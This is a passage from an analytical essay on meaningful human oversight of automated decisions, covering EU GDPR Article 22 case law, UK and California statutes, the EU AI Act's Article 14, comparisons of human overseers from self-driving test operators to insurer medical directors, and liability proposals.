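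The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The judges were concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender would usually be unable to.

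Article 22 still covers a score when a bank clerk signs every refusal it suggests. The judgment sensibly puts the duty to explain on the company that knows how the score works. But SCHUFA doesn't control how lenders use its scores, and the same score may be a decision at one bank and only advice at another. The court also didn't specify how much influence counts as strong.

A regulator could estimate the score's influence from a lender's records by comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off, who pose almost the same risk. If the lender refuses 95% of those just below it and 15% of those just above it, crossing the cut-off changes the outcome for about 80 in every 100 applicants near it. The jump would be much smaller if staff weighed each file independently. A large jump would show that staff added little near the cut-off, but not that the lender was wrong to trust the score.

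In February 2025 the court considered what a person can demand once Article 22 applies. An Austrian had failed an automated credit check for a phone contract costing €10 a month. The judges held that the company must explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

### What Uber's reviewers did

Unlike SCHUFA, which concerned the influence of a score, a Dutch case against Uber required judges to examine the human reviewers. Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud that its software had helped detect. Uber answered that a specialist team in Kraków investigated these cases and that two employees had to agree before the company closed an account.

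In 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted this as meaningful human involvement, relying on Uber's account of its procedure. Two years later, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely disagreed. It wanted evidence of what the employees had contributed, and found that Uber had not shown their part was much more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to give the drivers more information about the decisions, and a Dutch court later ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

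The appeal court's approach is harder on companies but fits Skitka's results for pairs better. Even when two reviewers must agree, they may both miss an innocent explanation, such as a phone that reports the wrong location, if they see the same fraud alert and neither contacts the driver.

A company that breaks these rules can now face much larger costs. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22. Keeping proof of a real human review costs far less than a fine of that size.

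### The UK allows more automation

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation may now make most of its significant decisions this way, but it must tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

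Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The change probably weakens companies' incentive to add a token reviewer, since they no longer need an exception to a ban when they openly automate a decision. It also lets them remove reviewers who were doing useful work. The old incentive remains for decisions based on sensitive data.

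The Act does not define "meaningful". It requires anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision came from profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics or predict their behaviour. Like the SCHUFA judgment, this makes the machine's influence relevant as well as the reviewer's presence. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify when human involvement is or isn't meaningful. They could require enough time and information for a review, or declare that a brief check is sufficient.

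The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The rule therefore appears not to apply if an officer could have rejected a result but never looked at it. A company in the same position would have to show that its employee's involvement was meaningful.

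The police can replace some safeguards with a later review. They may withhold the usual information and the right to contest a decision where necessary, for example to protect an investigation, but they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. That is a sensible compromise if telling a suspect would ruin the case. But the suspect can't correct a factual mistake in a review they don't know about, so the officer has to be particularly careful.

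### Involvement before and intervention after

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while an organisation is making a decision, from human intervention, which the person affected can request afterwards. Only involvement can take a decision outside the rules on solely automated decisions. An appeals team therefore doesn't stop the original decision from being solely automated, however many mistakes it corrects.

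The ICO's draft test for involvement asks whether the reviewer has real authority, understands the output and can override it, according to a summary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton. This covers much of what Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. The ICO published the draft in March 2026 and plans to use it in a statutory code, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the guidance as "forthcoming", nine months after the law took effect.

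In 2024, 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). Many organisations call their systems "decision support". The ICO infers that people remain involved in many of these systems. This is plausible, but companies also have a legal reason to prefer that label.

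In a separate survey of businesses using AI, 84% said they checked its output, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These answers show that checking is common, but not whether it catches mistakes. People can also misjudge their own reviews, as the clinicians in the knee-scan experiment did.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined the same problem in a report published on 14 September 2026. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and time to act on that view.

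Independence of that kind is hard to achieve. Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer did not help in the heart-sound experiment. A second reviewer who never sees the answer would be more independent but more expensive, so an organisation might use one only for a sample of cases.

The committee would also move much of the responsibility away from reviewers. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), argues that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026) reports that high-risk systems would need approval before use and that every company in the supply chain would have to exercise due diligence. The government's reply was due by 14 November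 but had not appeared by 1 December, when campaign groups complained about the delay in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

### California's rule on dismissals

California's SB 947, enacted in September 2026, applies a similar test to employers. From 1 July 2027 an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) sets different duties according to how much the employer relies on the system:

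| Reliance on the system | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Sole | The employer may not make the decision this way |
| Primary | Have a human corroborate the decision, and notify the employee in writing |
| Less than primary | No duty to corroborate or notify |

The law does not define "primarily", so an employer could argue that it owed the employee no notice because the system was one influence among several. The legislature partly dealt with this by shifting the burden of proof. In an enforcement case, once someone has shown that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This is useful because only the employer is likely to have records of what its managers did.

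The duty to corroborate is weaker than it may sound because a reviewer may use the data that produced the system's output, as well as personnel files, examples of the employee's work, witness interviews or other evidence. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because her scanner recorded no activity for 40 minutes. A manager who opens the scanner log will find the same gap and may consider the decision corroborated. The law allows but doesn't require the manager to talk to a colleague, who might reveal that the scanner had broken or that the worker had been helping someone who was hurt.

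In August, before the bill passed, Allwork.Space's *California Bill Aims To Stop Employers From Letting AI Make Firing Decisions* (2026) described a reviewer who would have to investigate independently. That would have been a better instruction because it requires the reviewer to find out what happened. A reviewer told to corroborate the AI's output may stop at the first fact that supports it. The enacted law does set one firm limit. The employer may not use the output for the decision if the employer can't corroborate it or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

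Legislators also narrowed the bill's coverage and enforcement. Earlier versions referred to "workers" and to "deactivation", the term ride-hailing companies use for closing a driver's account. The final duties cover discipline and dismissal of employees, so they probably exclude many drivers like those who sued Uber. Earlier versions would have let workers sue for damages, but the enacted law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

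The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes $100 worth of a manager's time, an employer that cared only about this penalty would save money by skipping the review unless its chance of having to pay the penalty was more than one in five. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, so the deterrent may be stronger. Employees also get a contact for questions and can request a description of the data the system used about them, which may help them find mistakes the reviewer missed.

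### Article 14 of the AI Act

By contrast, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies whether or not a person takes part in each decision. It requires designers to build high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. The Act classes certain uses as high-risk, including recruitment, decisions to dismiss workers and the assessment of people's creditworthiness.

Depending on the system and its risks, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

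- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and spot unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The Act divides duties between providers, which develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market under their name, and deployers, which use it. A provider must build in suitable oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and explain these measures in its instructions. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor how the system works. A company that builds a system for its own use may have both sets of duties.

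This division follows what each company can control. An employer that buys recruitment software can't redesign a screen that hides why the software rejected an applicant, and the developer can't stop the employer from giving one untrained person a thousand applications to check in a morning. The Act sets no maximum caseload, but an employer that allowed so little time would struggle to argue that it had given the reviewer the necessary support.

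A law that names automation bias improves on laws that assume a reviewer will catch mistakes. But awareness alone is a modest requirement, since reminders to verify did not help Skitka's students. A provider that takes the research seriously would test whether its display helps people reject bad recommendations, instead of just adding a warning to the manual.

The Act also requires human involvement in each case for one especially risky use, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The exception covers some of the situations where a false match could do the most harm, because it could lead to a person being detained.

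The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most of the listed uses, but amendments passed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices, the rules start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers wanted more time partly because the technical standards on how to comply were not ready. If software rejects a job applicant in 2026, the applicant therefore still has to rely on Article 22 and other existing law.

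### A test of participation and a test of ability

Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act can both apply to the same decision. Suppose a bank employee monitors an automated lending system and can stop it, but takes no part in an individual refusal. The bank may have met its oversight duties under the AI Act, while the refusal still counts as solely automated under the GDPR. The applicant would keep the right to contest it and ask for a human review.

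The GDPR test lets an individual argue in court about whether a person took part in a decision, as the Uber drivers did. Its main disadvantage is that a company's duties depend on human involvement, which the company can easily fake. The AI Act gives a company less reason to do so, because adding a reviewer doesn't remove its duty to make a system that people can oversee. But the monitoring experiments suggest that people who can oversee a system may still not do it.

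The AI Act only partly avoids the problem of staged human involvement. A system used for a listed purpose can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only prepares files for a human assessor. This gives developers some reason to describe their products as preparatory. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so most credit-scoring and worker-rating software should stay in the high-risk category.

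### Measuring a reviewer's contribution

None of these laws sets a minimum reading time or a minimum share of decisions that reviewers must overturn. A quota for overturning decisions would be a mistake. If a system got 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong, a 5% quota would force reviewers to overturn 500 decisions, at least 400 of which were correct.

Override rates are more useful for comparing reviewers who receive randomly assigned cases. If colleagues overturn 3% of decisions, the chance that a reviewer with the same rate would overturn none in 200 cases is about one in 440. An employer could spot such a difference without knowing the system's true error rate. It would be a reason to look at the reviewer's work, but it wouldn't prove carelessness, because the colleagues might be overturning too many decisions. The comparison also can't identify careless reviewers if everyone approves everything.

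A reviewer's authority to disagree is harder to establish from a log. A job description may allow a reviewer to override the system, while their manager complains whenever they do. An inspector could look at what happened after past disagreements, such as whether the manager reversed the reviewer's decision or marked the reviewer down for slow work. Interviews would also help, particularly with people who have left the company.

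Before a system goes on sale, a provider can more directly test the ability that Article 14 requires. It can give typical users a realistic workload with planted errors, then measure how many errors they catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly reject. For most of the uses the Act lists, providers assess their own compliance, so a regulator would need to see the full results and the test conditions. A deployer would then have to repeat the test under its own working conditions.

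## What the cases share and where they differ

Almost nobody has run such a test on the people described so far, so the best available way to compare them is by what each could see and do, and by who took the blame when things went wrong.

| Person | What the rule assumes | Time to act | What they can see | What they can stop | Who bears the blame | Where oversight now sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
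| Uber's test operator | A driver watching the road | Two to four seconds | The road, but no useful alert | The car | The operator, in criminal law | After the crash, two operators and a camera |
| Driver using Autopilot | A driver watching the road | About 11 seconds in Key Largo | The road | The car | Driver two-thirds, Tesla one-third | The driver, with the car checking attention |
| Driverless vehicle (nobody driving) | Originally, a driver able to control it | None | Nothing | Nothing, unless it has a stop button | National law decides | Safety case, approval, monitoring in use |
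| Airline crew | A commander, and two pilots on duty | Seconds to an hour | Instruments and each other | Almost anything the automation does | The pilot in command | The cockpit, training and incident reports |
| Screening radiologist | One or two doctors reading each image | Whatever the workload allows | The whole image and the AI's marks | Any result | The radiologist | The reading itself |
| Doctor behind Utah's AI prescriptions | A clinician who prescribes | Enough at first, later none beforehand | The patient's answers, and photographs or pharmacy records | At first any prescription, later only future ones | The company, and perhaps the doctor | Staged approval, then samples |
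| Insurer's medical director | A doctor who decides | 1.2 seconds on average, which Cigna disputes | Mainly codes | Any denial | The insurer, in a pending lawsuit | The signature, then appeals |
| Trader | Someone watching in real time | Too little for one order, minutes for the algorithm | Totals and alerts | The algorithm, but not completed trades | The firm | Limits set in advance |
| Reviewer of decisions about people | Meaningful involvement, if the company wants lighter duties | No legal minimum | Often only what the system used | Any decision, on paper | The company | Review before the decision, or on request afterwards |

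Time pressure is only a limited explanation, since no machine was forcing the medical director to hurry. In both the Arizona prosecution and the Citigroup fines, blame mostly follows the duties the law had already assigned.

### Which of them could oversee anything

Sterz and colleagues' four conditions (the power to change the result, enough knowledge, self-control and the right intentions) separate the cases more sharply.

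| Person | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test operator | Yes | Mostly | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Driver using Autopilot | Yes | Partly | Doubtful | Mostly |
| Airline crew | Yes | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Screening radiologist | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, though lawsuits favour agreeing with the AI |
| Utah doctor who approves each case | Yes | Partly | Probably | Probably |
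| Utah doctor who checks samples | Only over later cases | Partly | Probably | Probably |
| Insurer's medical director | Yes | Hardly | Doubtful at 3,000 claims a day | Doubtful, since the insurer is the employer |
| Trader | Over the algorithm | Partly | Usually | Mixed, since blocked trades cost money |
| Reviewer of decisions about people | On paper | Often unproven | Depends on workload | Depends on the employer |

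The Uber operator is the hardest to classify. If the job was so dull that a normal person could not have kept watching, she lacked self-control, and on Sterz and colleagues' account she was not morally responsible. If she could have watched but preferred a television show, she lacked the right intentions and was both ineffective and responsible. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, leans towards the first reading and treats the streaming as the brain's response to having only passive monitoring to do. The second reading fits the evidence at least as well, because her phone was streaming throughout the trip. The two failures may also overlap. Psychologists speak of "learned carelessness" when someone neglects a task for a while and nothing bad happens, and Sterz and colleagues think it could count as either kind of failure. Their account also allows several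 people to be responsible at once, which suits this case because Uber had the recordings and the power to act on them.

How much the medical director could know depends on whether one considers a single claim or a day's work, because she could have opened any one file but not 3,000. The crew of Air France 447 met all four conditions for most of the flight, then lost track of what the aircraft was doing when it mattered. A job can therefore look well designed on average and still fail to meet the conditions in an emergency.

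### Did the law put them there?

Staffing rules can keep people in automated work. AEI's *Human by Law* cites American freight trains, which must carry two crew members, while European countries have gone down to one. This difference is fair evidence that the law explains the second crew member, although American freight trains also tend to be much longer.

The claim that law keeps nominal humans in place fits Utah best. Once the software issues prescriptions without prior approval, a doctor's name stays on them mainly because prescribing law requires one. The claim fits insurance only partly. Without the rule that only a doctor may refuse claims, Cigna would probably have let its software refuse them alone. But the signatures took about a second each because Cigna wanted to cut the cost of each refusal.

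The law also keeps a second pilot on airliners and a second reader in German breast screening, but both catch some of their colleague's mistakes, so neither is there in name only. A different complaint is that these rules may require more people than safety needs.

In the two fatal car crashes, law was not the main reason for having a driver. Uber's software was unfinished and Autopilot could not handle a junction, so both cars would have needed a driver even if no statute had required one. Weak regulation let Uber decide how many people to put in a car and let Tesla decide where drivers could use Autopilot. In trading, orders became too fast for people to handle individually, and EU law brought some people back as monitors. Citigroup's monitors then failed because of holiday cover and filtered alerts.

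Data protection law gives companies an obvious reason to add a token reviewer, but there is little direct evidence of how many do it for that reason.

The claim is about half right. Law often explains why a person is present, but that person's ability to do anything useful depends more on workload, equipment and pay. Employers control these conditions, and most of these rules barely mention them.

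### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection.

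An agency can get around rules against solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants. Reviewers are supposed to understand the system for their review to be meaningful, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

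Green's second objection is that the promise of human review makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts blame onto front-line staff. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A tool that is usually wrong can still supply leads if investigators check them properly, so the chief had a point. But he and the companies had chosen a tool that depended on such checking, and Green holds them more responsible than the investigators.

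Green would make an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is suited to the decision, that this one is trustworthy, and that staff can oversee it. It would test the oversight in experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the council agrees. Green would ban some uses outright, because good oversight cannot make a system acceptable if it violates people's rights.

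The best reply is that even poor reviewers may prevent a great deal of harm. Michigan's false fraud accusations were much rarer when a person had looked at the case, and Green himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Refusing an algorithm also does harm if the officials it would have helped make worse decisions without it. A council that approves a long agency report may also understand it as poorly as a tired reviewer understands a score.

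Even so, Green's demand for evidence before use is persuasive, because a council has weeks to consider one system and can ask outsiders for help. His broader conclusion about human ability seems too strong outside government. The clinicians reading knee scans improved on their AI. They had an advantage over judges, because doctors can usually establish whether a ligament was torn, while a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have come back to court.

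### Lobel's case for automation

Green worries that human oversight makes bad algorithms acceptable, while Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, is concerned that it prevents good ones from being used. She observes that lawmakers insist most firmly on having a person involved when the stakes are highest, even where machines perform better. She wants them to compare people and machines on the same measures, including accuracy, access, how easily someone can trace a failure, and how fast each improves. She argues that where the machine clearly performs better, the law should sometimes require its use, and sometimes bar people from intervening.

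In 2023 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required a human safety driver in every self-driving truck. Lobel approves of the veto. The bill's supporters wanted to protect the state's 60,000 truckers as well as road safety, but she thinks governments should deal with lost jobs separately, through retraining, tax and welfare. Her example from aviation is a rule that lets airliners fly 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. She exaggerates when she describes this as taking humans out of the loop, because two pilots are still watching and can disconnect the autopilot. The EU's trading rules would be a better example for her, since they already require limits that a trader cannot override.

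Her argument is strong where human intervention does harm, as when participants in the heart-sound experiment rejected an AI that was nearly always right. The main reply is that a machine's better average is not enough reason to remove the person, who may have information the machine lacks. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that a blood transfusion is available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one. A legal duty to automate could also outlast the evidence for it if the system or its users changed.

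Lobel and Green disagree about risk scores in criminal justice. Lobel says the evidence shows that such algorithms reduce racial bias overall. Green cites studies in which racial disparities in pretrial detention grew after courts introduced scores, because judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Both could be right if the score is fairer than a judge working alone but a judge using the score is not. One remedy would be to remove the judge's discretion, and another would be to withdraw the score. Choosing between them requires comparing whole arrangements, as the Swedish screening trial did, and very few fields have such a comparison.

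### What a nominal human might still be good for

Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government. Its defenders can argue for this safeguard without claiming that the human catches many errors, because a named person can answer for a decision and gives someone who wants to contest it somebody to argue with. Unlike software, a doctor who might lose a licence has a reason to refuse an outrageous instruction. Paying people to approve decisions also slows an organisation that would otherwise automate in haste. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people regarded legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved.

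But most of these benefits require more than a named signatory. Someone who never opened the file cannot give the real reasons for a decision, only reasons invented afterwards. The threat of losing a licence does little if the doctor doesn't recognise what to refuse. If a signature makes a decision look fairer without making it fairer, fewer people may appeal. Blaming the signatory can also protect the managers who chose the system from being held accountable.

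The most convincing defence of requiring human approval is that it acts as a brake on automated refusals, even if the person is inattentive. But this depends on each approval taking effort, and at Cigna the brake stopped working once doctors could sign in batches. A legislature that wants fewer automated refusals could cap them or charge for them, which would be harder to evade. Similarly, people can probably contest decisions more effectively when they can request a proper review afterwards.

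### Matching blame to control

Several writers want liability to depend on what people could actually do. Green would reduce, but not remove, an operator's blame where the agency had no evidence that anyone could do the job. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the theory of computation to distinguish three arrangements. In the simplest, a person only monitors, and the system reaches its result regardless. In another, the person answers one question at the end, and that answer becomes the result. In the most involved, the person and the system exchange questions and answers along the way. They want the law to assign responsibility according to the arrangement, so that people who had little influence do not become scapegoats. This classification is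 a helpful start, but Cigna's medical directors would fall into the middle group, with full formal power over every denial. A court would also have to ask how much time they had and what they saw.

Htin starts from the Hand formula, a standard test for negligence. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*. If a hospital buys an AI because it detects patterns humans cannot see, a doctor cannot check those findings. *B* is then effectively infinite, so it makes no sense to blame the doctor for not checking them.

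The formula is more informative if *P* is how much the precaution reduces the probability of a loss. Suppose a system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. A design change that halves that chance is worth up to $50,000 a year. A reviewer who would catch one failure in fifty is worth up to $2,000 a year. A company that hired the reviewer and skipped a $20,000 design change would have been negligent, even though it had a human in the loop.

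Htin would require employers to design the overseer's job around what people can do and to train overseers on failures. After an unexplained harm, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised safety standard. Employers and developers would both have to report failures. The standard is the weak point, because a developer can complete all the paperwork and still sell a system that nobody can supervise. Htin rejects strict liability, under which a developer pays whether or not it was careless, partly because it might crush open-source projects. But Crootof and colleagues note that IDx-DR, a system that makes diagnoses without a doctor, carries malpractice insurance, so some companies can evidently bear more risk than Htin's plan would give them.

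European law is moving some way in this direction. The EU dropped its planned AI Liability Directive in February 2025. But member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that let a court presume a defect, or presume that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*).

Penalties on overseers can also make them worse at the job. Let *p* be a reviewer's estimate of the chance that the machine is wrong, *A* the personal cost of approving a wrong output, and *O* the personal cost of overriding a right one. A reviewer who wants to stay out of trouble overrides only when

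*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *O*, or *p* > *O* / (*O* + *A*).

If wrongly overriding the machine and wrongly approving its output carry the same penalty, the reviewer overrides whenever the machine is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for a mistaken override is four times as large, the reviewer has to be more than 80% sure the machine is wrong before overriding, and will sign many outputs that they think are probably wrong. Doubling both penalties may make reviewers check more carefully, but it doesn't change the threshold, so it won't make them more willing to override.

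Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may avoid overriding when they expect trouble explaining it, which is a form of defensive signing. They offer this only as a possibility, but it is consistent with the finding that mock jurors were harder on doctors for rejecting an AI's advice. An employer could reduce the pressure by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals, so that agreeing is no longer the easy option. Courts and managers could judge an override by what the reviewer knew at the time, though neither measure would excuse a driver who watches television at the wheel.

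### Other places to put the check

Testing the person and the machine together before use gives the most direct evidence of whether oversight works, but the result may not last. Green cites evidence that judges' use of risk scores changed over time, so he wants agencies to keep tracking overrides after launch.

Automatic limits act faster than any person and apply to every case. They do not stop harmful actions that stay within the limits, and a badly chosen limit can itself cause harm, as Uber's one-second delay on hard braking may have done.

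Checking only some cases lets people spend longer on each. Sterz and colleagues describe one method, conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system acts alone if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On some tasks this made the joint decisions more accurate. But the 95% is an average across all cases, so the system may do much worse on an unusual group, and the guarantee fails if new cases differ from those used to set it up. Random samples can reveal such problems, though usually after they have harmed some people.

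Holding the organisation responsible affects the people who choose the equipment, staffing and workload. It is the only one of these options that could have stopped Uber from removing its second operator or Cigna from letting doctors sign off in batches. But regulators often depend on the company's own records, and a rich company may treat fines as a cost of doing business. Htin recommends mandatory failure reports, which would help regulators and insurers compare companies. The organisation also still needs someone on duty with the authority and instructions to stop the system, which Knight Capital lacked for 45 minutes.
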